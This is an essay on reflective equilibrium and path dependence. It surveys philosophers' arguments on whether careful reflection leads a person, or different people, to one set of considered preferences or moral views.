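# Reflective Equilibrium and Path Dependence: Does Reflection Lead to One Set of Considered Preferences?

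## Considered preferences, reflective equilibrium and the meaning of convergence

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles agree, after the person has adjusted each to fit the other. The philosopher John Rawls named this state in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The term also refers to the method of seeking it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method develops the more general idea that what ought to count is what a person would judge or want after careful reflection, not what they judge or want now. People rely on that idea when they advise a friend or draft a living will.

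The idea of considered preferences works smoothly only if reflection leads a person to one set of them. If she could reflect carefully and reach either of two opposite views, depending on which book she read first, then "what she would want on reflection" could refer to either view. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this happens and how much it matters, and modellers and experimenters later joined the debate.

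### The case against first answers

A person would accept some reasons for distrusting her own first answer, such as that she was frightened, had misread the facts or stood to gain. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) uses such reasons to define considered judgements as those a person makes calmly, without hesitation, with adequate information and with no stake in the answer. He also presumes that she has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. The same standard applies outside morality, as when a court removes a judge who owns shares in the defendant company.

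The filter concerns only the conditions in which someone judged, so a calm, informed and disinterested person can still hold a dreadful view with complete confidence. Its details can also affect where reflection leads. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight uses an example to argue against requiring confidence. Two principles, P and Q, each give verdicts on the same ten cases. A person leans weakly towards all ten of P's verdicts. She holds one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If she discards her weak judgements before she starts, only Q matches any judgement she has left. If she keeps them, P does better in nine of the ten cases, and she may well end up accepting it. Knight concludes that weak judgements should be included at the start, even if reflection later rejects some of them. The example also bears on convergence, because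 two people with identical opinions can start from different judgements if they filter those opinions differently.

Desires are open to similar doubts. Rawls notes that a desire may rest on a false belief, arise from a sweeping generalisation or a chance association, or owe its urgency to an earlier period of deprivation. He follows the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for whom a person's good is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to her and adequately realised them in imagination. Nobody ever has such complete foresight, and a considered preference requires less. It is a preference that a person holds after information and reflection, as opposed to a first response. A bad origin does not by itself make a desire irrational, though. Rawls counts such a desire as perfectly rational if it fits well into the person's plans.

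### From Goodman to Daniels

Considered judgements can still contradict one another, and reflective equilibrium is a method for resolving those contradictions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces the method to Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which dealt with logic. Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the particular inferences that people accept on inspection, and that a particular inference must be rejected if it conflicts with a rule that people will not give up. For example, a gambler who feels that red is due after a run of black drops that inference on reflection, because keeping it would mean abandoning ideas about independent events that serve her well everywhere else.

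Rawls applied the procedure to justice. He calls the result an equilibrium because principles and judgements coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles her judgements conform to and what those principles rest on. Some convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points" that any theory must fit, though even these remain open to revision. People are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, and there they look to the principles for guidance.

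Suppose someone believes people should always keep their promises. She has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way she finds a neighbour who needs driving to hospital. She is certain that she should drive him, so she amends her principle to allow breaking a promise when someone urgently needs help. A week later, she thinks it would be fine to cancel a promised visit to her uncle because she has received a better invitation. The amended principle doesn't allow this, and the only reason she can find for widening the exception is that she would enjoy the other evening more, so she gives up the judgement. Her principle and judgements now agree, after she has revised the principle once and a judgement once.

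The method did not determine which side of the conflict she should revise. Rawls makes the same point about his own use of it, where the principles come from a hypothetical contract. If they clash with firm judgements, he says, one can change the terms of the contract or revise the judgements. A choice point is a moment at which the method permits more than one way to resolve a conflict. Much of the dispute about convergence is over how many choice points there are and how much they affect the outcome.

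Reflective equilibrium can also be narrow or wide. A person reaches narrow reflective equilibrium when she considers only principles that roughly match the judgements she already holds and resolves the discrepancies. She reaches wide reflective equilibrium when her judgements and principles agree after she has also weighed rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories. The promise-keeper has reached a narrow equilibrium at most, because she has not yet considered the utilitarian view, which judges each promise by the consequences of keeping it. Considering that view might lead her to replace her principle.

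Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, described it as a fit among considered judgements, principles and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or of morality's role in society. To avoid double counting, he required the background theories to draw support from judgements other than those the principles already match. Otherwise the theories add nothing to the narrow equilibrium. Rawls thinks the wide version is the one that matters to moral philosophy. He doubts that anyone can reach it, since no one can examine every possible theory and every argument for it, and in his own book he compares a handful of familiar views.

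Accounts of reflective equilibrium also differ over how freely a person may revise her convictions. Michael DePaul, whose distinction Knight adopts, contrasts a conservative reading with a radical one. On the conservative reading, a person's initial convictions and their relative strengths determine every revision, so any competent reasoner, perhaps even a machine, could work out the result for her. On the radical reading, she may revise whatever reflection suggests, however committed she was at the start, and she may respond to experiences as well as arguments. Knight imagines a white middle-class man whose moral views shift after he watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. The radical reading makes the result depend less on where a person starts than the conservative reading does, but much more on what she happens to encounter along the way.

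### Four questions about the end of reflection

After describing the method, Rawls asks whether a wide reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone could reach it. He adds that the initial judgements, or "the course of reflection itself", may affect which equilibrium people arrive at. He does not pursue these questions, which he says are far beyond our reach. He assumes that people in equilibrium would either hold roughly the same principles or divide along a few traditional lines, and for the purposes of the book he considers only the views of its author and its reader. This is reasonable for a book on justice, but it does not separate several different questions.

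Reflection may have no endpoint, meaning a state that further reflection of the specified kind would not change. In a later chapter, on the stability of societies, Rawls remarks that a system is in equilibrium when it persists as long as no external force acts on it, and that some systems have no such state while others have many. Applying this to reflection requires deciding what counts as external. A rival moral theory is external to a narrow equilibrium, but considering rival theories is part of reaching a wide one, so a view that the next good argument would overturn is not an endpoint of wide reflection. Someone who merely gives up has not reached an endpoint either. Rawls thinks it sensible to deliberate only as long as the likely improvement is worth the time and effort, which suggests that most actual reflection ends well before the point where nothing more would change the person's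 mind.

Convergence within a person means that she reaches the same endpoint by every permitted route. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, explain that one might doubt this because the method's rules leave some choices to the person reflecting, and that several philosophers have built formal models to find out how often those choices change the result. Critics have raised two complaints, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately. David Copp objects that a person may change her mind over the years while the relevant facts stay the same, in which case she may never have reached an endpoint. D. W. Haslett objects that several combinations of principles and judgements may fit together for her at a single time, so she may have several endpoints available.

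Convergence between persons means that people with different starting points reach the same endpoint. It does not imply convergence within each person. Students who read the same books in the same order may end in agreement, although each would have reached a different endpoint on another syllabus. Two people may also each have only one possible endpoint, but not the same one. Agreement between people guarantees convergence within each person only if they would agree whatever route each of them took. Deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and take part in group discussion, give some evidence about convergence between persons.

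Whether an endpoint is correct or has any authority is a separate question. T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender of the method, points out that one can grant that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that they are justified in accepting the principles they reach. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the extreme example of someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill at random. If everyone started with that judgement, they might all converge, but their agreement would not be a reason to think they were right. The existence of several endpoints need not discredit any of them either. On Scanlon's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, two conflicting equilibria may be equally justified.

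### Starting point and route

Rawls's remark suggests a useful distinction between dependence on initial judgements and dependence on the course of reflection. An endpoint depends on the starting point if different initial judgements lead to different results. It is path dependent if it varies with the route taken, such as the order of cases or the choice made at a conflict, and this can happen even when the starting point is the same. People may be comfortable with an endpoint that grows out of their own initial convictions, but dependence on the route is harder to accept. Few would defend a belief by citing the order in which they heard the arguments for and against it.

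The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article discusses whether a hospital should consider age when it rations scarce treatment, to show how reflection can surprise people. Many begin by thinking that age is as irrelevant as race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule favouring the young, if it applies throughout everyone's life, does not create the inequality between persons that a racial rule would. Against this lifetime argument, one can object that each patient stands to lose all the life she has left, and that her claim to keep it is as strong at eighty as at thirty.

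Maria has no settled view. If she hears the lifetime argument on Monday, she adopts the principle that fairness compares whole lives. When she hears the opposing argument on Tuesday, it seems to her to describe a single moment in a life, which by her principle is the wrong thing to compare. If she hears the opposing argument first, she adopts the principle that only present need counts, and the lifetime argument then seems an excuse for penalising today's patient for advantages she had fifty years ago. Either way her principles and judgements agree, but she reaches opposite views from the same initial opinions and the same two arguments.

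The example is limited because it assumes that Maria reads the later argument through the principle she has just adopted and never reconsiders the earlier step. If she compared the arguments side by side and asked how each would have struck her had it come first, she might settle on one view whatever the order, or she might stay undecided. So the conclusion depends heavily on which routes of reflection are permitted. Someone who believes in a single endpoint will say that Maria stopped too early. A sceptic will reply that reconsidering is another step, which also happens in some order, and that nothing guarantees these order effects will eventually cancel out.

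### What is right and what one wants

Maria's question is about what is right. If she judges that age should count and her brother judges that it should not, they disagree, and at least one of them seems to be mistaken. If she wants to be a nurse and he wants to be a sailor, they have no disagreement to settle. Rawls builds this contrast into his theory. People need shared principles of justice because those principles order the claims they make on one another. They do not need to agree about what makes a life good, and he thinks it is good that their ideas about it differ. So a theorist of justice has reason to hope that different people's views converge, while a theory of individual good does not require convergence.

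Convergence within a person matters to both considered preferences and reflective equilibrium. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. He notes that this criterion is hypothetical in much the same way as his criterion of justice, so the same doubts about convergence apply. He concedes that the principles of rational choice often fail to identify a single best plan, and that people must in the end choose by considering how much they want each thing. Choices also shape later wants, since someone who enters an occupation gradually acquires many of its aims. A woman who could have become a nurse or a sailor might endorse her life after twenty years of either.

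In practice the two kinds of attitude are often mixed. A person who tells a pollster that she prefers a higher inheritance tax may want it for her own sake, think it just, or both.

Rawls can leave people's considered preferences somewhat indeterminate because, in his theory, the details of their plans do not affect what justice requires. He argues that indeterminacy is a bigger problem for utilitarians. They aim at the greatest satisfaction of rational desire, so any indeterminacy in what people would rationally desire makes their account of what is right indeterminate too. A guardian or doctor who tries to do what a patient would have wanted on reflection has a similar difficulty. If reflection could have led the patient to more than one set of preferences, someone still has to decide which set to act on.

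## The view that reflection leads to a single endpoint

Nobody would face that decision if careful reflection always brought the patient to the same preferences. Several philosophers and at least one economist have given reasons to expect something like this. Their shared idea is that people disagree with one another, and with their own past selves, because they lack facts, reason badly, fail to imagine what an option would be like, or want one answer to be true. These faults differ from person to person and from day to day, so once people correct them, their answers should differ much less. Similarly, two people who add up the same long column of figures may get different totals at first, but they expect to agree after checking their work, whatever order they added the figures in.

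The comparison relies on the column having a correct total that checking leads people to. Someone who believes that reflection on desires and moral views has a single endpoint has to explain what corresponds to the correct total and why reflection would lead everyone to it.

### Smith's argument from reasons to desires

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives the most ambitious explanation. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he goes through the argument again and explains where he now thinks it fails. The argument begins with what justifies an action. A doctor has good reason to vaccinate a child because the vaccination brings about something desirable, the child's health. Smith proposes that a state of affairs is desirable because a person would want it if nobody could fault her desires by reasoning.

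Smith takes most of his standards for faulting desires from the philosopher Bernard Williams. As Sobel explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), the person must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes using her imagination to consider the options. Smith adds that she must not be depressed or apathetic and that her desires must form a coherent whole.

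Two people could meet all these standards and still want very different things. One might want above all that the world contain more pleasure, and the other that it contain more knowledge. If desirability varied with such differences, each person's reasons would depend on what she happened to want, and Smith thought that morality could not then be objective. He therefore added that a state of affairs is desirable only if everyone with faultless desires would want it. "Everyone" includes all possible agents, because even if every actual human wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and other creatures might have wanted something else.

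This condition explains what convergence would achieve but doesn't show that it will happen. Smith expected convergence because he thought desires follow beliefs. A person who believes something is desirable but doesn't want it is incoherent, so as argument changes her beliefs about what is desirable, her desires should change too. He expected arguments to become more refined as religious influence declined and critical thinking improved, and he expected people to lose confidence in claims those arguments did not support. Fully ideal reasoners would hold the same beliefs about what is desirable and have the same desires.

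If he was right, order effects are limited to an early stage of reflection. Suppose Maria's view about age and scarce treatment still depends on which argument she heard on Monday. Then she must still lack some information or hold some incoherent views, and further reflection should shrink the difference between the views she would reach under each order. A difference that survived full information and full coherence would be evidence against the theory.

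### Tastes and ideals

Reflection will not make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. *The Moral Problem* deals with it by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. Michael Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there. He and a wine drinker therefore want the same thing for anyone who has a given taste.

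Sobel admires this answer but thinks it works only for tastes. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty, by contrast, is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. For full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and they would also have to share the same ideals. But some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about clothes, while others treat fashion as a taste.

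Many ideals are personal, meaning that the people who hold them don't think morality or rationality requires anyone to hold them. A farmer's daughter may want to be someone who keeps the family land, even if she one day feels like selling it, without thinking less of people who sell theirs. For full convergence, rational reflection would have to lead people to give up every such ideal, or show that they are wrong to think it optional. Requiring true beliefs and coherent desires seems unlikely to do either.

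Smith also argued that without convergence, people could not have any reasons at all, since a reason that depends on what someone happens to want rests on an "entirely arbitrary matter". Sobel replies that liking chocolate better is reason enough for him to choose it. On Smith's view, a person who learned that other rational agents had reached different desires would lose even her reason to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. Even without convergence, he says, people could argue about what she has reason to do, because there is a fact about what she would want if she deliberated properly.

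On Sobel's reply, different people need not converge on the same desires, and a doctor acting for one patient does not need them to. But the reply relies on the assumption that every proper route of deliberation would lead that patient to the same desires.

### Evidence from the history of moral argument

Smith also offered evidence that people do converge. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* divides this part of his case into two steps. The first is that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, so we can expect fully rational people to agree. The second is that the best explanation of this tendency is that people are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that reasoning alone can establish. Smith added that people who disagree still share much of their evaluative vocabulary, that argument helped to end past disputes that once looked as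 deadlocked as today's, and that poor reasoning explains some of the remaining disputes.

Sobel answers that moral agreement has had many causes besides facts and logic. Much of the argument that produced it contained errors of fact and logic, or was addressed to people in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, or the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument's merits. A shared vocabulary shows that people agreed before they began to argue, so it cannot show that argument brings people together. Supporting the prediction would require a series of historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

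Religion makes the historical record even harder to use. Smith expected moral reasoning to improve as religious authority weakened, but Sobel points out that much of the agreement in the record relied on that authority. Good arguments might still produce agreement by themselves, but the record mixes too many causes to settle whether they would.

### Parfit on the meeting of moral theories

The British philosopher Derek Parfit was sympathetic to Smith's view. In a passage from 1984 that Sobel quotes, Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would all reach agreement, as in mathematics. By the time he published *On What Matters* (2011), he was more hopeful that they would, and he supported this hope with an argument about the main moral theories.

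Parfit argues that three tests for moral principles, in their best versions, select the same principles. His Kantian test selects the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. The contractualist test, which comes from Scanlon, selects those that nobody could reasonably reject. The rule consequentialist test selects those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and Parfit claims that these reasons always make it rational to choose the principles that would make things go best, even for someone who would lose by them. For any significantly worse set of principles, some people would lack sufficient reason to choose it. The Kantian test therefore selects the same principles as rule consequentialism. He argues that nobody could reasonably reject these principles either, because other people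 would have stronger objections to the alternatives. He compares the defenders of the three theories to climbers going up one mountain from different sides.

If the argument works, a person could begin as a Kantian or as a consequentialist and reach the same principles, so one important difference in starting point would stop mattering. But the argument depends on the claim that people always have sufficient reason to accept the principles that are best overall, which someone who gives more weight to her own life or her children's can deny. In the second volume, Susan Wolf objects that the revisions lose what is distinctive in the original theories, such as the Kantian concern for autonomy. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, do not accept the combined theory. Even people who accept it may disagree about which outcomes are best and would then derive different principles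 from the same formula.

Parfit also thinks that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepts that if people in these conditions still disagreed deeply, he would find it hard to go on believing that they were recognising moral truths.

The order in which someone hears two arguments is a very clear case of a distorting influence, so Parfit should expect its effect to disappear in ideal conditions. He should also expect people's views to move closer together as they reflect on more of the relevant arguments. To test this, investigators need to list the distorting influences beforehand. If they count an influence as distorting only because it leads people to disagree, the claim that people would agree in ideal conditions becomes true by definition.

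### Careful reasoners who stay apart

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a similar difficulty for reflective equilibrium in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who starts out convinced of a duty to kill at random. This person can follow the method flawlessly and keep the conviction. Someone with ordinary convictions can follow it just as well, and the two will end up with very different views. More care would not bring them together, since neither has made a mistake in using the method. Admitting only judgements that people are justified in holding could exclude the first person's conviction, but this requires some other way of finding out which judgements are justified, and much of the agreement would then come from that other way.

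The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies from defenders. They argue that the objection has most force against narrow equilibrium, because in wide equilibrium the person must reconcile her judgement about random killing with everything else she believes. They also resist screening judgements in advance, because the screening standards might conflict with theories she would accept on reflection. Knight compares her to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings while apparently following scientific procedure. Yuri Cath suggests that a perverse conclusion may not be unreasonable for someone who starts from beliefs so different from ours.

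These replies defend the method as a way of justifying beliefs, but they give little reason to think that the two people would come to agree. Cath's suggestion makes most sense if they would still disagree.

Smith now accepts that the objection defeats his original argument. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them had failed to reason ideally, Smith would already have to know what is desirable, which the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish. In 1994 he attributed such failures to group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he did not show how to identify either fault without presupposing the conclusions that ideal reasoners would reach. He agrees with McGrath that one could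 still hold that there is a moral truth which some careful people never find, but anyone who holds this has given up the claim that reflection leads to a single endpoint.

Smith's new argument begins with what it is to be an agent, which is to have desires and use beliefs to satisfy them. An ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do. Her own present actions can get in her way by frustrating what she will want later, and other people can interfere with her. She will be more reliable if she and everyone around her want all agents to have the capacities to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. So Smith treats the lack of either desire as a fault and concludes that all possible ideal agents share both.

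This is much less convergence than he claimed in 1994. Apart from the two shared desires, ideal agents may live very differently from one another, and he adds that the same agent may choose to live very differently at different times. The weights of the two desires also remain vague. He suggests using reflective equilibrium to make them more precise, starting from the two desires instead of from confident moral convictions, and he expects that people will still need social rules to settle the rest. Most of what a patient wants for her own life falls outside the shared desires, so her preferences could depend on the route her reflection took, however long she reflected.

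Even the limited agreement follows from the definition of an ideal agent. Sobel had remarked in 1999 that one can guarantee convergence by stipulating that people have deliberated properly only if they reach approved conclusions. Smith defends his definition by arguing that it makes ideal agents more reliable than a rival definition does, but he defers the argument that it is the best one available.

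### Daniels on making disagreement tractable

Daniels claims, more modestly, that wide reflective equilibrium can make moral disagreements easier to deal with. Suppose a utilitarian is willing to impose a loss on one patient to secure a larger gain for another, just as one person might accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Her opponent objects that this ignores the fact that the loss and the gain fall on different people. If they only compare their judgements about patients, they may soon run out of things to say. If they seek wide equilibrium, they can also ask what each believes about persons and how deep the division between one life and another is. Arguments about personal identity bear on that question and don't simply repeat their judgements about patients.

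Scanlon's advice for comparing two equilibria helps in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have people look for where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgements, revised them differently or considered different principles, and at each point they can ask who made the better decision. Maria could do this with her own two possible routes. She could also learn from psychology that order affects judgement and try to compensate. Wide reflection should therefore reduce order effects when people know about them and can correct for them.

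Even tractable disagreements may not end in agreement. Questions about personal identity are not obviously easier than questions about justice, and each background theory gives people something else to disagree about. Any conflict between a theory of persons and a firm judgement about patients also creates a new choice point. Agreement may also be only partial. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral philosophies would accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. They could still disagree about almost everything else.

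### Plott and the discovery of preferences

Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences, but subjects in their experiments often make inconsistent choices. To reconcile the two, the American economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996, which holds that people have stable preferences that they do not fully know at first and discover through practice. He describes three stages. People new to a task choose somewhat impulsively and with little understanding of their situation. After repeated choices with real incentives and feedback, they choose in a more considered way that reflects stable preferences. Later they also take into account how other people are likely to choose.

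If Plott is right, order effects should be largest at the start and fade with practice. For example, someone at her first wine auction might bid £30 for a bottle because the one before it sold for £40. After she has overpaid a few times and drunk what she bought, the previous price should stop affecting her bids. Plott gives much less reason to expect the same improvement from someone who repeatedly thinks a question over without incentives or feedback.

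A bidder whose bids become steady with practice may have discovered a preference she already had or, if people construct preferences as they choose, she may have settled into a habit. To tell the difference, an experimenter could give similar groups of people different sequences of early prices and see whether their bids converge with practice. If each group became steady at a different level, practice would have stabilised their preferences without removing the influence of the early prices. The hypothesis must also specify how much practice is enough, because otherwise its defenders can blame any lasting inconsistency on inexperience.

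People also get little feedback on many of their most important preferences. The bidder can taste the wine and bid differently next week, but a patient who refuses a ventilator cannot find out how she would have felt about accepting it. Maria could spend years on a hospital committee without learning from experience that she had given age too much weight.

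## The view that reflection leads to several defensible endpoints

Pluralists about reflection think that Maria might never find a single correct weight for age, however good her feedback. They hold that careful reflection rules out many positions, including most of those that people start with, but leaves more than one defensible. Michael DePaul, who proposed the radical reading of the method, expects wide reflective equilibrium to bring people closer together. But in a 2013 encyclopaedia entry he predicts that they will end up divided among a small number of significantly different moral views, rather than agreeing on one.

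This view is as old as the method. Nelson Goodman thought the method could justify different sets of principles, and he called his position "radical relativism under rigorous restraints", as Beisbart and Brun point out in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). Catherine Elgin, who developed Goodman's ideas into a general theory of knowledge and understanding, defines reflective equilibrium in a way that allows more than one endpoint. Baumberger and Brun report in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2021) that she requires the parts of a system to be reasonable in light of one another, and the whole to be "as reasonable as any available alternative" given the person's earlier commitments. A system can meet this standard without beating its rivals, so two equally good systems can both qualify. The word "available" also makes the standard provisional, because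 a better theory developed later could disqualify a system that meets it today.

### Two ways to make one set of beliefs coherent

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, discuss Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people to provide a good life for everyone, and that respecting people means leaving their economic choices alone unless those choices harm others. She also believes that determinism is true and that it leaves nobody responsible for what they do. She is considering two principles. The first is utilitarian and divides resources to maximise total well-being. The second is close to Rawls's, and gives everyone fair access to social advantages while letting people keep what they deserve under rules that do most for the worst off.

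Neither principle fits all of Oona's beliefs. If she gave up her beliefs about desert and non-interference, the rest would fit the utilitarian principle and her determinism. But she is more confident of her moral beliefs than of any theory of free will, so she chooses the Rawlsian principle. She now wants taxes to pay for education and healthcare rather than for a good life for everyone, and she allows the state to interfere when inequality would undermine equal opportunity. She also finds an argument that people can be entitled to their earnings without deserving them, which reduces the conflict with determinism.

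Oona would have had to give up some of her original beliefs under either system. If she had been surer of determinism, she might have become a utilitarian by reasoning just as carefully. The example doesn't prove that both systems are endpoints, because Oona has considered only a few arguments. Someone who expects a single endpoint will say that a better understanding of free will would eventually favour one system.

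### The burdens of judgement

Rawls came to think that many disagreements would survive good reasoning. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributes the lasting moral and religious disagreements among reasonable people in a free society to what he calls the burdens of judgement. The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations are relevant may give them different weights. Moral and political concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases. Strong considerations of different kinds may support both sides, which makes an overall assessment difficult. People also assess evidence and weigh values in the light of their whole experience of life, which in a modern society differs from person to person.

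Smith and Parfit attributed most disagreement to ignorance, bad reasoning and distorting influences. The burdens of judgement are different sources of disagreement, so correcting everyone's mistakes would not remove them. More time and information would help people assess complex evidence, but would do less to resolve differences in experience. A nurse can read about life at sea, but she cannot also spend forty years as a sailor and then compare the two lives impartially.

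Rawls's list explains why different people reach different conclusions. It doesn't show that one person's reflection could end in several places, although someone who finds two considerations very hard to weigh against each other might settle the matter either way. Kauppinen and Hirvelä say that Rawls took divergence between people to cast doubt on objective moral truth, and that this was partly why he turned to a political kind of justification. He still hoped for agreement on political principles, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "full" reflective equilibrium. In that state, everyone would have reached a wide equilibrium, and everyone's considered judgements would support the same political conception.

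### Beisbart and Brun's defence

Beisbart and Brun examine eight common objections to reflective equilibrium and look for a version of the method that survives them all. In their version, the method justifies a position as a way of understanding a subject through a theory. The person's commitments and theory must support each other and fit her background theories. The theory must also serve her epistemic goals, such as simplicity and wide scope. Her final commitments must respect the ones she began with, and some of them must be credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest.

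These requirements can conflict. A moral principle that people can easily apply may be less accurate than a complicated one. Someone who cared only about truth would count the lost accuracy as a defect, but someone who wants to understand a subject must balance accuracy against other goals. Two people can balance these goals differently without either making a mistake.

Beisbart and Brun then consider how people reach different equilibria. Some have different goals or background theories, and no account of justification could be expected to make them agree. Others begin with different commitments. Beisbart and Brun argue that critics exaggerate the effect of this because they underestimate how much the method makes people revise their commitments. Any differences that remain are compatible with justification, which depends on what a person has to reason from. Two detectives with different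 evidence may each be justified in suspecting a different man, even if only one man committed the crime.

Reaching different positions is more troubling if people share their commitments, background theories and goals. Beisbart and Brun think this can happen because nobody has time to try every order of resolving conflicts, and the order someone picks may affect the result. It can also happen because two positions are equally good, or good in ways that nobody can compare. Their example from physics is Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory, which are rival solutions to the measurement problem, roughly the puzzle of why a measurement has one definite result when quantum theory seems to allow several at once. Each theory does better than the other by some standards and worse by others. Beisbart and Brun think it would be strange to respond by inventing a new theory of justification, and they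 add that rival theories of justification allow such ties too.

Beisbart and Brun accept that an ideal reasoner could try every order and follow the one that led to the best final position. Longer reflection should therefore reduce differences that arise because people have explored too little, but it would not break a tie between two equally good positions.

Beisbart and Brun's defence doesn't settle which of a patient's two justified views a doctor should act on, though philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. They also leave open whether someone who knows that her position is one of several equally good ones should hold it less firmly. They say that this question arises for every theory of justification. That is a fair reply to critics of reflective equilibrium, but it doesn't help the patient decide how firmly to hold either view.

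### The charge that anything goes

Some critics object to reflective equilibrium because it allows several endpoints. In 1974, Peter Singer objected that Rawls's method made the soundness of a moral theory relative to the people who held it. He suspected that most intuitive moral judgements came from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that had outlived their use, and he thought it might be better to start again from self-evident axioms. Richard Brandt complained that making such judgements coherent merely reshuffles people's prejudices. More recently, Sem de Maagt has argued that the method gives no way to choose between conflicting equilibria, so it is arbitrary which one a person accepts. D. W. Haslett went furthest, worrying that the method could justify everything and therefore justified nothing.

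Haslett's conclusion needs a much stronger premise than the existence of several endpoints. The equation x² = 9 has two solutions, 3 and −3, but no other number solves it. To show that any view is acceptable, a critic would have to show that every view, or nearly every one, is an endpoint for somebody.

Defenders can point to views that the method excludes. According to Beisbart and Brun, someone who denies that promises have any force has changed the subject and can hardly be offering a theory of promises. A person also cannot reach equilibrium by relabelling her existing opinions as principles, because a list of opinions is not a systematic theory. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected that some people's judgements fit a principle that licenses the gambler's belief that red is due after a run of black. Elgin answers that probability theory gives anyone who accepts it a reason to reject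 the principle. Some sets of beliefs may also be so disordered that reflection on them never reaches an equilibrium.

These replies work only if the person accepts enough other claims that count against the bad view. A gambler who has never heard of probability theory may be justified in his mistake, and Beisbart and Brun accept that people can be justified in believing things that others know to be false. The same goes for Kelly and McGrath's random killer, although Kauppinen and Hirvelä note Yuri Cath's point that the killer would need a whole set of terrible judgements and, most likely, some terrible background theories.

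Loose rules are a more serious problem. Kauppinen and Hirvelä count 256 possible variants of the method and note that many versions don't specify how a person should adjust her beliefs. Some would let her reach equilibrium by coming to believe that her principles and judgements agree when they don't. Defenders could dismiss that move as ad hoc, but she could also revise the standards for what counts as ad hoc if those are open to revision. The charge that anything goes is therefore strong against the vaguest versions but much weaker against versions with definite rules, one of which modellers have since tested by simulation.

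### Views that differ and views that contradict each other

Even a method that excludes most complete systems might accept every individual judgement in at least one system. Hard work might deserve a reward according to one endpoint but not another, and the same might be true of every moral question. Folke Tersman argues against this conclusion in *Reflective Equilibrium* (1993). He claims that a demand for coherence makes it unlikely that one person is justified in believing something while another is justified in denying it, and virtually impossible if the level of coherence is high enough. Beisbart and Brun do not assess the argument, because it depends on how coherent a person's beliefs are. It also does little to reassure people whose beliefs are much less coherent than that, which probably includes everyone.

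Tersman also distinguishes between systems of belief that differ and systems that contradict each other. Two systems differ if one contains a belief that the other lacks. They contradict each other if the beliefs in one together imply that a belief in the other is false. For example, Ann thinks that Sam should drive to see his uncle tonight because he promised to. Ben has never heard of Sam, but he thinks that nobody should drive on icy roads to keep a social promise, and he knows that tonight's roads are icy. Ben's beliefs contradict Ann's even though he has no opinion about Sam. If Ben had views only about zoning laws, his system would differ from Ann's without contradicting it, and someone could accept both.

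Counting endpoints can therefore exaggerate how much people disagree. Ten people might reach ten different but compatible endpoints, like partial maps of the same town. Pluralism is controversial only if some endpoints contradict one another, as Oona's two systems do on whether hard work earns a claim to reward. At most one of two contradictory views can be true, though both may be justified.

Preferences need a slightly different test, which is whether a person can satisfy both. If reflection could lead a woman to prefer either nursing or life at sea, neither preference would be false, but she may be unable to satisfy both. Preferences for nursing and for living near the coast don't conflict, because she could do both.

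### Learning where other people ended up

Elgin and Tersman (2018) both respond to the problem of several endpoints by arguing that two people who discover they have reached contradictory endpoints may have reason to start reflecting again. Beisbart and Brun explain that the discovery gives each person a reason to look for where their reasoning diverged, as Scanlon advises, and that this may lead them to revise their views and converge. Beisbart and Brun leave open how often this would happen, because it depends on how people change their opinions in response to one another's.

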